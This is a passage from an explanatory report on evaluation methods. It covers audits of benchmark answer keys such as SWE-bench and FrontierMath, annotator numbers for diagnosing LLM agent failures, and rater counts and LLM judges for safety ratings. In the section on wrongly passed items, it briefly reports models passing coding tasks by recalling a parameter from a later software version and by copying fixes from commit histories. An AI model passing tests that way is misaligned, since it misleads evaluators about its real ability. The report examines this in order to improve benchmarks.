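| ImageNet, Vasudevan and colleagues | 676 apparent mistakes of one model | Five researchers, with discussion | 44% not clear mistakes |
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | Three developers | 68.3% removed |
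| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | At least six engineers, then another team | 59.4% flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents | 286 flagged by a filter | Agents and one researcher | 70% broken |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | The same 286 | Five engineers | 87% broken |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Whole benchmark | AI-assisted review, then human review | 42% corrected or removed |

Spending more time on each item could explain the later findings, but only the ImageNet study measured that time. Its experts took 13 times as long as crowd workers and found almost the same share of wrong labels. However, a judge can see most of what they need in a photograph at once, whereas a fault in a proof or a test may take hours to find. OpenAI's reports on the coding benchmarks do not give the time per problem, so how much longer the later reviews took is unknown.

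The type of check probably matters more. A reviewer who reads the original solution beside its tests will see that they fit together, because programmers wrote both for the same change. To discover that the tests are too strict, the reviewer has to think of a different correct solution, and the surest check is to write it and run the tests. The agents that examined SWE-bench Pro could do this. OpenAI does not say whether the 2024 developers ran any code. For a mathematics problem, the equivalent is to solve it without seeing the official answer, which could take a specialist days.

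Strong models now supply many of these alternative solutions. In August 2024, the best GPT-4o set-up that OpenAI tested solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and that November no tested model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath. At that time, most failures were weak evidence of faults in the tests. When a much stronger model repeatedly reaches an answer that doesn't match the key, reviewers can check that specific answer instead of searching for an unknown fault. One expert who checks it thoroughly may be more useful than three who only read the problem and its official solution.

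A model's answer can also mislead reviewers. The crowd workers who accepted "scorpion" for the camel spider could see the classifier's suggestion. So it is better to show reviewers the model's answer only after they have given their own, as OpenAI did with its engineers in July.

### Wrongly passed items

Reviewing only a model's failures can raise its score but not lower it. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items and reviewers find that 50 of its 100 failures were correct answers. Its score rises from 80% to 90%. If 40 of the passes were actually wrong answers, the true score would be 82%, but reviewers would have to check the passes to find that out.

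GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. On SWE-bench Pro, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

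Tests can also be too weak and accept incomplete solutions. OpenAI's engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their ImageNet review, because they never checked images where every model they evaluated agreed with a wrong label.

Reviewing a random sample of passed items would fill much of this gap. For SWE-bench Verified, six engineers could each review the same 60 of the 362 unaudited problems. That would take 360 reviews, less than half of the 828 or more that the audit required. The engineers would need to see the models' solutions as well as the tests, because a model that remembered the answer can pass a sound test.

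### Who carries out the review

Developers benefit from finding that their models' failures are faults in the test. OpenAI ran all three SWE-bench reviews and reports its models' scores on these benchmarks. Four of the five panelists who reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes worked at Google, and the model was trained on one of Google's internal image collections. Panelists also saw the model's answer and its confidence when judging. None of this shows that the verdicts were biased, and OpenAI's audits also cast doubt on its own models' successes. But the results would be more convincing if they came from outside reviewers who didn't know which model gave each answer.

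Epoch AI does not develop the models it scores on FrontierMath, but OpenAI funded the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Before the revision, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could also see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. OpenAI could therefore check the answer key when its models failed on the problems whose solutions it could see, and other developers could not.

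## Diagnosing failures of language-model applications: one domain expert or several annotators

Unlike a benchmark, a support chatbot or a legal research tool usually has no answer key, so someone has to read its outputs and decide which are failures. That person also has to name the kind of failure, because looking up the wrong document needs a different fix from misreading the right one.

### The case for a single expert

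Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who publish an online guide to evaluating language-model applications, think one person should usually diagnose an application's failures. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), they advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality. For a mental health chatbot this would be a psychologist, and for automated customer support the director of customer service. The expert can listen to colleagues but makes the decisions.

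With one expert making the decisions, a team avoids conflicting labels and doesn't have to wait for a committee to agree. Husain and Shankar argue in hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* that the expert also knows things about the users and the product that written instructions never fully capture. Outside annotators who lack this knowledge often label superficially, and outsourcing keeps the people who could improve the product from seeing its failures for themselves.

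The work is also quick. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (hamel.dev, 2025) suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, or 36 to 90 seconds each.

Husain and Shankar make an exception for large organisations and for products that span several domains or cultures. In those cases, several people should label the same outputs independently, measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, discuss their differences, refine the instructions and repeat the process until they agree consistently. But if a team seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad. They also accept experts from outside the company. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its systems for medical content.

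All of this is practitioners' advice, and the range of 20 to 50 outputs is a rule of thumb. Husain and Shankar cite no experiment in which one expert and a group of experts separately diagnosed the same application and developers compared the resulting repairs.

### Reading, grouping and counting

Husain and Shankar call the expert's work "error analysis". Suppose an online shop wants to improve its support assistant. The director of customer service draws 100 traces, which are complete records of what the customer asked, what the assistant looked up and what it answered. For each failure, the director writes a short note in plain words, such as "quoted last year's return period" or "promised a refund that only staff can approve". The director has no prepared categories at this stage, so an unexpected fault isn't put under a label that doesn't fit.

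The director then groups similar notes into failure types and counts the traces that show each type. If 12 traces contain outdated policies and 3 contain unauthorised promises, the developers would probably update the policy documents first. The director then reads new traces and repeats the process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise advises developers to base their first list of failure types on their own system's traces, and warns that one trace can support several explanations of a failure.

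Failures are hard to count after a repair because the same request can fail differently each time. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures of AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a browser. When they reran each task three times without any repair, the original failure came back in only 68% of the runs, and 41% of the failures came back all three times. A developer who changes something, runs the task once and no longer sees the failure could easily have been lucky.

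### Criteria that change during the reading

The expert's standards can also change between the first trace and the last. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening when nine people who use language models at work tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. A language model proposed criteria and wrote the checks, while the participants marked outputs as good or bad. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but even those who had started by grading refined their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and her colleagues call this criteria drift. Their study was qualitative, so it does not estimate what share of grades typically changes.

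In the shop example, the director might let curt replies pass in the first 40 traces and then decide that they are failures. The count of curt replies would be too low, perhaps by 40%. In the next review, the director would apply the new standard from the start, and the assistant would seem to have become ruder.

The simplest remedy is to reread the early outputs once the criteria have settled. At Husain and Shankar's pace, rereading 20 outputs takes 12 to 30 minutes. The director could also mix a few old outputs, without their labels, into each later review and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. Fixing the criteria in advance would make the counts more consistent, but the director would learn much less from the outputs.

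### Three groups of experts

Researchers who label the failures of AI agents usually rely on several experts. The records of an agent's work are harder to read than a customer conversation, because an agent may take dozens of steps and several agents may pass work to one another.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which six expert annotators examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The study used a more formal version of error analysis, which involved writing free notes, grouping them and reading on until new traces showed no new types of failure. This produced MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in three groups. When the annotators first applied the categories independently, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.24. They discussed their differences, then labelled two new sets of five traces each and reached 0.92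 and 0.84.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts on AI agents to identify the agent and the step responsible for each of the 184 failures in the Who&When data set. The experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They divided the logs among themselves and marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, instead of voting, and then each expert reviewed another's labels.

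For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recruited four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging from logs. The annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, using categories the researchers had defined beforehand. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds.

| | MAST | Who&When | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Six experts | Three experts on AI agents | Four with software experience |
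| Origin of the categories | Free notes, then discussion | Definition of a decisive error | Set in advance |
| Reported agreement | Kappa 0.24, then 0.92 and 0.84 | 15% to 30% of labels uncertain at first | Reviewers changed 5% to 6% of steps |
| Time | Over 20 hours each, about 10 hours on disagreements | 84 hours in total | 110 to 120 minutes per trace, including checks |

The TRAIL figures add up to between 270 and 300 hours for all 148 traces, with about 70% of that time spent on the four rounds of checking. The Who&When experts needed about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, Husain and Shankar's half hour would cover one trace, so their time estimate applies only to short outputs.

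Zhang et al. and Deshpande et al. used their labels to test whether language models could find the failures. Neither group reported repairs based on the experts' diagnoses.

### Agreement after discussion

The first kappa in MAST is the most useful for judging the single-expert rule. It was 0.24, which means that experts who read the same traces often disagreed about what had gone wrong. A developer who hired only one of them could therefore have got quite a different list of failures depending on which expert they hired.

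The later values show that the annotators had learned to apply the same definitions to traces they had not discussed, though ten traces is a small sample. They had worked out the definitions together, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the definitions are right. Kappa also rises when people merge two categories they keep confusing, even if they understand the failures no better. One could test the categories by giving the written definitions to experts who had missed the discussions and seeing whether they reached similar verdicts.

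In Who&When, only one expert labelled each log at first. If that expert felt confident, as happened for 70% to 85% of the labels, the only further check was by a colleague who could see the verdict. Most of the data set therefore began as one expert's opinion, much as Husain and Shankar would recommend. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) follows nearly the same procedure with three annotators who each had at least a year's experience with such systems. Discussion can bring out evidence that only one expert noticed, as it did with the yellow taxi in the ImageNet review. It can also favour whoever argues best, and readers can't tell from the unanimous label which happened.

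Another reason TRAIL's figures look better than they are is that most steps contain no error and so require no choice of error type. To assess agreement, reviewers went through 1,141 steps in 63 further traces and changed about 62 of them, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. In the main data set, 29% of the steps contain an error. If the share was similar in the reviewed traces and all the changes concerned such steps, the reviewers changed nearly a fifth of the steps with errors. They also saw the existing labels, as did the second person who checked the ImageNet components, so their verdicts were not independent.

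### Three experts on the same failures

Two studies from 2026 had several experts label every failure independently. Their results differ a great deal.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that even experts disagreed about which step caused a failure in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers hired three freelancers, who had to pass an interview and a trial, to read 289 logs. Without guidance on which strategy was correct, the freelancers marked every step that contributed to the failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done instead. In one of the paper's examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start with code. Both views can be reasonable, so the researchers kept all the answers and ranked the steps by the share of annotators who marked them.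 They advise developers to first repair the steps that every annotator marked.

They also criticise Who&When for accepting only one step per failure, which means an automated judge is marked wrong for naming another plausible step. The best automated method in the original study found the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. In the new study, language models that answered several times often named steps that the experts had marked. Some of this improvement is automatic, because several attempts and several accepted answers make a match more likely. Some of the experts' disagreement may also be oversight, since when one of three marks a step, the other two may have missed the mistake. Showing them the written reason would test this.

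Luan and colleagues found more agreement. Their three annotators had software-engineering backgrounds, practised on examples with known labels and followed shared guidance. Their task was to choose the earliest step in each failure at which a repair was possible. All three chose the same step in 396 of the 536 failures (74%), exactly two agreed in 118, and all three chose different steps in the remaining 22.

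If one of the three annotators, picked at random, had worked alone, that annotator would have matched the majority in about 89% of failures, with a third of the labour. In about 39 failures, or 7%, the other two would have agreed on a different step, and in 22 more there was no majority. This is a fairly good result for the single-expert rule, provided that the expert has clear instructions and the majority is usually right.

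The three annotators agreed less on the type of failure, with a kappa of 0.62 for assigning each failure to one of four main categories. A fourth annotator read everything, including the other three's labels, and could overrule them all. This arrangement is close to having a benevolent dictator with three advisers. For 113 failures, the fourth annotator's final set of categories differed from the combined list that the three had proposed. Luan and colleagues measured agreement only among the first three, so the final labels still depend on one person's judgement.

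They also measured how often a targeted repair works. Their software replays a recorded run up to a suspicious step, applies a correction there and lets the agents continue. With one attempt per failure, this repaired 108 of the 536 failures (20%). The best method that restarted the task from the beginning repaired 37 (7%) with up to three attempts. Knowing where a run went wrong is therefore useful, but we can't tell from these figures whether a group locates the step better than one expert.

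Researchers could help answer that by replaying the 140 failures on which the annotators chose different steps, correcting one proposed step in each replay. They could then check whether correcting the majority's choice led to success more often than correcting a lone annotator's. Most repairs fail wherever one applies them, so perhaps only a few dozen of the 140 would be informative.

### A second expert on 30 outputs

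One expert is well placed to set the standard. If the director of customer service decides that curt replies are failures, a vote among outsiders can't show that this is wrong for the shop. But one expert can miss an entire kind of failure. Suppose the assistant asks customers for personal details it doesn't need, and the director doesn't see this as a problem. The director will count zero failures of this kind, just as if the assistant never did it, and rereading the same outputs is unlikely to help.

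The quickest check is to have a second expert read a random sample without seeing the first expert's verdicts. Reading 30 short outputs would take less than 45 minutes, but a sample that small gives only a very rough estimate of overall agreement. If each expert calls 6 of the 30 outputs failures and they agree on 28, kappa is 0.79, but the true rate of agreement could be between about 79% and 98%, and kappa between roughly 0.33 and 0.94.

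The table assumes that the second expert recognises every failure the first one overlooks. If the second expert also misses some, a small sample is even weaker evidence that the first has missed nothing.

| Share of outputs with an overlooked failure | Chance that 30 outputs include at least one | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
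| 1% | 26% | 299 |

If the second expert finds nothing new in 30 outputs, the first may still be overlooking failures in as many as 9.5% of all outputs. At that rate, an expert who marks 20% of outputs as failures would be missing nearly a third of the real ones. Thirty outputs are enough to reveal a kind of failure that the first expert often misses, but finding a rare and serious one takes a larger sample or a deliberate search.

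Reading 149 short outputs takes 1.5 to 4 hours, which most companies can spare once. Agent traces like those in TRAIL take 30 to 40 minutes each, so reading even 30 of them would take 15 to 20 hours.

When the two experts disagree, they should first find out why. If they apply different standards, the director can decide and write the decision down. If the director overlooked something, the director has to add the new failure type to the list and reread the earlier outputs for it. A second director of customer service would probably overlook the same things, whereas someone who deals with data protection might notice the needless questions within a few conversations.

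## Safety and toxicity ratings: when three to five raters are too few

A customer service director can decide what counts as a failure in one shop, but nobody has that authority over whether a chatbot's joke about a religion is unsafe. Careful people who understand the question disagree, partly because they have had different experiences. More raters can show how many people hold each view, though they won't settle the disagreement.

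Developers usually collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the majority's answer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to research on labels for training models, not for evaluating them. A reply that all five raters call unsafe gets the same label as one that only three of them call unsafe. This loses little if the other two were careless, but if they meant their ratings, the label hides that many people see nothing wrong with the reply.

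Even if all five votes are kept, they give only a rough estimate of how many people would call a reply unsafe. If 60% of people would call it unsafe, five random raters have a 32% chance of a majority voting it safe and an 8% chance of all calling it unsafe. A 3 to 2 split for unsafe is consistent with about 15% to 95% of people finding the reply unsafe. If 60 of 100 raters call it unsafe, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

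### DICES: 104 raters per conversation

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to measure such splits. Raters judged conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of two collections, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In the larger collection, 60 to 70 raters from India and the United States judged each of 990 conversations.

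For the smaller collection, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and safety policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict was "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report in *ALTRA-TEST* that the raters' agreement was 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa.

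Aroyo and colleagues also compared racial groups. On a chance-corrected measure, Latinx raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By the raw share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These groups had only 13 to 25 members each, so the differences may not hold for the wider population. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from disagreement caused by mistakes or badly designed questions.

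A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all 350, and the reverse happened on 4%.

More raters from the same pool would hardly have changed this. At an agreement of 0.20, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 104 ratings a reliability of 0.96, so another 104 people would have produced nearly the same results. The experts wrote the guidelines for raters and may have noticed violations that laypeople missed, in which case their label is the better one. They may also have applied a stricter standard than most of the public would, and then the better label depends on whose standard the developer wants to follow.

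### Splitting a fixed number of ratings

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 ratings and wants to know which of two models better matches human judgement. Assigning K raters to each of N items takes N × K ratings, so the developer could have 1,000 items with one rater each or 10 items with 100 raters each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues used simulated ratings to find the best split between items and raters per item.

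For each item i, they drew a list of probabilities β_i, such as a 70% chance that a rater says "unsafe" and a 30% chance of "safe". They tuned these draws to resemble real data. The K human ratings followed β_i, and so did K answers from model A, which was therefore as good as a second group of people. Model B's answers followed a distorted version:

$$\gamma_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\beta_i + \varepsilon\,\varrho_i$$

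Here ϱ_i is random noise and ε is its share, for example 0.3. They ran each comparison 1,000 times, and another 1,000 times with the two models' answers randomly mixed so that neither model was better. The p-value is the proportion of mixed comparisons in which chance produced a larger lead than A's real advantage. They considered a comparison reproducible if its p-value was at most 0.05.

They scored the models in four ways. Majority accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the whole split of answers, by adding up the differences between the model's share P_A and the human share P_G for each answer m:

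$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m}\left|P_A(m\mid i)-P_G(m\mid i)\right|$$

If 60% of people call a reply unsafe and 40% call it safe, a model that always answers "unsafe" is at a distance of 0.8 from the human split, and a model that also splits 60 to 40 is at 0, although both get the majority answer right. "Wins" counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human split than the other. KL divergence is another measure of the distance between two splits.

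The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that brought the p-value to 0.05 or below at ε = 0.3, and the K with the lowest p-value at that total. The data are social media comments (Toxicity), the DICES conversations, texts that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets.

| Data | Majority accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
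|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 1,000 (K = 300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 2,500 (K = 60) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 1) |
| Jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 80) | 500 (K = 500) |

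Total variation needed the fewest ratings on every data set, sometimes tied with other measures. It always did best with many raters per item, while majority accuracy usually did best with one or two.

Suppose 70% of people call a reply unsafe, model A says "unsafe" 70% of the time, and model B says it 60% of the time. With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human 58% of the time and B 54%. With about 100 of each, nearly every majority is "unsafe", and even B's majority matches the human majority 98% of the time. The gap between the models shrinks from four points to two, and the same budget covers a hundredth as many items. Total variation still shows the difference, because B's split is on average about twice as far from the human split as A's. With only one rating and one answer per item, total variation gives the same information as accuracy.

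### Eighty raters and six conversations

At 500 ratings and K = 80, a developer would compare two chatbots on about six conversations. For the comments and D3code, the best splits for total variation leave seven or eight items. Such small sets are enough in the simulation because model B has the same share of noise on every item. A real model might be worse only at medical questions, and six conversations could easily include no medical questions.

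The best K also depends on the statistical tool. When Pandita, Korn and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, still using 500 ratings, the best K for total variation on DICES was 7. Other values of K may also bring the p-value below 0.05, so the K with the lowest p-value isn't a minimum requirement.

K counts the model's answers as well as the human ratings, so part of the advantage of a large K comes from sampling the model more often, which is much cheaper than hiring people. The researchers did not separate this effect from the effect of adding human ratings. They also did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say was beyond their budget.

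Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say developers often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* lists "at least ten" raters as a requirement in its key points. This overstates the advice, because one rater per item was best for majority accuracy on three of the five sets.

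The 1,000-rating figure is not general either. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a related simulation with a smaller difference between the models. The totals there ranged from 200 to 10,000 for mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's ratings and people's. The best number of ratings per item (K) was 50 or 100 on six of seven data sets and 1 on the seventh.

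### Raters who are strict about everything

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice the same people rate many items, and a strict rater is strict about most of them. Suppose that the same K raters judge all N items and that the developer wants the average score. With σ_I² for the variance between items, σ_R² for the variance in raters' strictness and σ_E² for everything else, the variance of the average is

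$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}.$$

Rating more replies does not reduce the middle term, which comes from differences between raters. If raters' personal rates of calling replies unsafe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a panel of five will typically be off by 9 points and a panel of 100 by 2.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took this into account by resampling real ratings instead of drawing invented ones. For DICES, they compared using one group of raters for every conversation with drawing new raters for each. For the toxicity set, where the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, they kept the batches together.

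| Data and measure | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| DICES, majority accuracy | 5,000 (K = 40) | 5,000 (K = 40) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (K = 9) | 1,000 (K = 20) |
| Toxicity, majority accuracy | 500 (K = 1) | 2,500 (K = 1) |

For mean absolute error, which here compares splits of answers much as total variation does, the best K rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity set. These values are approximate. The researchers tried no K above 100, so the best value for DICES could be higher. Between 10 and 100 they tried only 20, 40, 60 and 80, so 9 and 20 are only two tested values apart. When they made model B only slightly worse than A (ε = 0.2), the best K on the toxicity set rose from 8 to 10, and the number of ratings needed rose from 1,000 to 2,500.

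The larger budgets are probably the more dependable result, but resampling has limits too. The toxicity set has few raters per comment, so a panel of 20 includes the same people several times. The models' answers also came from groups of human raters, who have their own habits. A real model's answers don't come from such a group, so the simulation may exaggerate how much strictness disturbs a comparison.

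The follow-up also weakens the rule that majority accuracy favours many items. On DICES, the best K for accuracy was 40, even with new raters for every conversation, whereas *Forest vs Tree* found a best K of 1. The difference may arise because the two simulations add noise to model B in different ways. With the same raters throughout and ε = 0.2, accuracy could not separate the models on DICES even with 50,000 ratings, but mean absolute error separated them with 2,500. Using a measure that takes in the full split of ratings can therefore save more ratings than adjusting K.

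### What an automated judge saves

An automated judge can rate thousands of replies for little money, but its ratings may differ systematically from people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes to have it rate all N replies while people rate a random sample of n. If Y_i is the human rating of reply i and m_i the rating predicted from the automated judge, the estimated average human rating is

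$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (Y_i - m_i).$$

Suppose an automated judge labels 80% of 2,000 replies safe. People then rate a random sample of those replies, and the share they label safe is 10 percentage points lower than the judge's share for the same sample. The corrected estimate is 70%. Because the sample is random, this correction works even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge saves fewer human ratings.

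Let n* be the number of human ratings that the developer would need without an automated judge, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge predicts. Solving Kim's variance formula for n gives

$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}.$$

In Kim's example, n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the automated judge rates 2,000 replies, so people need to rate only 65. Even with unlimited automated ratings, people would still need to rate at least n*(1 − R²), or 60.

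An automated judge can save far fewer human ratings when the task is rating safety. Agreement on DICES is 0.20, so even a judge that predicted exactly how people split on each conversation could account for only about 20% of the variation in single ratings. The formula then requires 164 human ratings instead of 65. Kim's method also doesn't measure how divided people are, because it assumes one human rating per item and treats disagreement as noise.

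A developer who overestimates R² will collect too few human ratings. For example, 65 human ratings give the precision of 200 if R² is 0.7, but of only 126 if it is 0.5. Kim therefore suggests planning with a low estimate. Collecting more human ratings for the kinds of reply that the judge predicts badly also helps a little. If R² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 replies and 0.3 for the other, the best split needs 94 human ratings and an even split needs 101.

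### Replacing one rater in three

Omar and colleagues' ALTRA-TEST checks whether a model can replace a human rater. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the mixed panel's agreement with the all-human panel's. The model passes if the mixed panel's disagreement is reliably less than 1.1 times the human panel's. Disagreement is 1 minus agreement, so on DICES, where the human panel's agreement is 0.20, a model could pass with a mixed-panel agreement just above 0.12.

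In simulations with known correct answers, 88% of models that were better than the human raters passed the test with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of worse models passed. About 100 items, or 300 human ratings, are therefore often enough, although yes-or-no questions require more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because even random answers can pass when people hardly agree.

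They tried 18 models on 20 data sets, leaving out any pairing where the model could not process the data. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, they passed in 95 (47%), but picking the best of several attempts makes lucky passes more likely.

Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra) and two Google models (Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B) passed on DICES with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately in 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, but the other three failed among Latinx raters. To repeat this check, a developer needs at least three ratings per item from every group, so five racial groups alone would take 15 raters.

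Passing the test supports replacing one of three raters, but not all three, because automated judges often share errors, as the nine models in Kohli's panel did. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the human raters. If the crowd did overlook violations in the 30% of DICES conversations that only the experts called unsafe, a model could overlook the same ones and still pass.

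### Deciding whether one reply is a bug

The numbers from *Forest vs Tree* and its follow-up apply to comparing two models, and Kim's apply to estimating an average. A developer who is debugging often has a single reply and has to decide whether to change the model because of it. With only one reply, there is no trade-off between the number of raters and the number of items. The decision depends on how many people have to find the reply unsafe before it counts as a bug, and that threshold doesn't have to be a majority.

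Suppose a developer wants to repair replies that 30% of people find unsafe, but not those that only 5% find unsafe. The table shows how often each rule would flag the two kinds of reply if the raters were a random sample.

| Rule | 30% find it unsafe | 5% find it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five raters | 16% | 0.1% |
| At least one of five | 83% | 23% |
| At least two of ten | 85% | 9% |
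| At least four of 20 | 89% | 2% |

A majority vote among five raters would miss most of the replies the developer wants to fix. Flagging a reply when even one of the five calls it unsafe catches most of them, but also flags nearly a quarter of the replies that almost nobody minds. With 10 to 20 raters, both mistakes are fairly rare. Developers could save money by asking five people first and adding 15 only if the votes are divided, but 17% of the replies that 30% of people find unsafe would still get five "safe" votes and pass.

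Someone who knows a developer's written policy well will often be more useful than 20 members of the public for judging whether a reply breaks it. The experts who labelled DICES did this kind of work. The 20 members of the public are better suited to judging whether the policy itself is too strict or too lenient.

Who the raters are can matter more than how many there are. Suppose that 80% of people in one ethnic group find a reply unsafe but only 5% of everyone else does, and that the group makes up a fifth of the population. Overall, 20% of people find the reply unsafe, so a majority vote of 100 random people would almost certainly call it safe. A majority vote of five random people from the group would call it unsafe 94% of the time.

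## Medical labels: experts and crowds compared through the models trained on them

A medical question usually has a right answer, even if only a specialist can find it. Researchers can therefore ask how many laypeople it takes to match one expert. They can also train one model on the laypeople's labels and another on the expert's, then compare the models.

### Four laypeople for one expert

The best-known answer to how many judges are needed is four, and it comes from language tasks unrelated to medicine. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten answers per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall.

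Six experts had rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues correlated each expert's ratings with the average of the other five to see how well one expert typically agrees with the rest. They then averaged the ratings of several laypeople and looked for the smallest group that "matched" an expert, meaning only that the group's average correlated with the experts' ratings at least as well as a single expert's ratings typically did.

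| Rating | One expert | Ten laypeople | Laypeople needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | More than 10 |

The figure of four is for all seven ratings pooled. About 15 laypeople would probably have been enough for fear, by the reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula. The comparison also favours the laypeople, because it compares a group's average with a single expert. An average of two or three experts would have been harder to match.

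Ten laypeople also did well on the other tasks. They were 89.7% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of items in two parts of the collection. They put pairs of events in the right order 94% of the time. Their vote on 177 uses of the word "president" differed from the experts' answer only once, in a case the experts had gotten wrong.

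Snow and colleagues also trained a simple emotion classifier on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. Averaged over the six emotions, its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.116 when it was trained on one expert's ratings, and at 0.135 when it was trained on one lay rating per headline. The lay ratings came from several people, so one person's habits probably affected them less. But both classifiers performed so poorly that the difference is weak evidence about which labels were better.

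### Fifteen workers or one medical student

Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, gave crowd workers a task that seems to need medical knowledge. Each item was a sentence from a medical abstract with two terms marked, such as a drug and a disease. Fifteen workers per sentence chose one or more relations between the terms from a list of 12, including "treat" and "cause".

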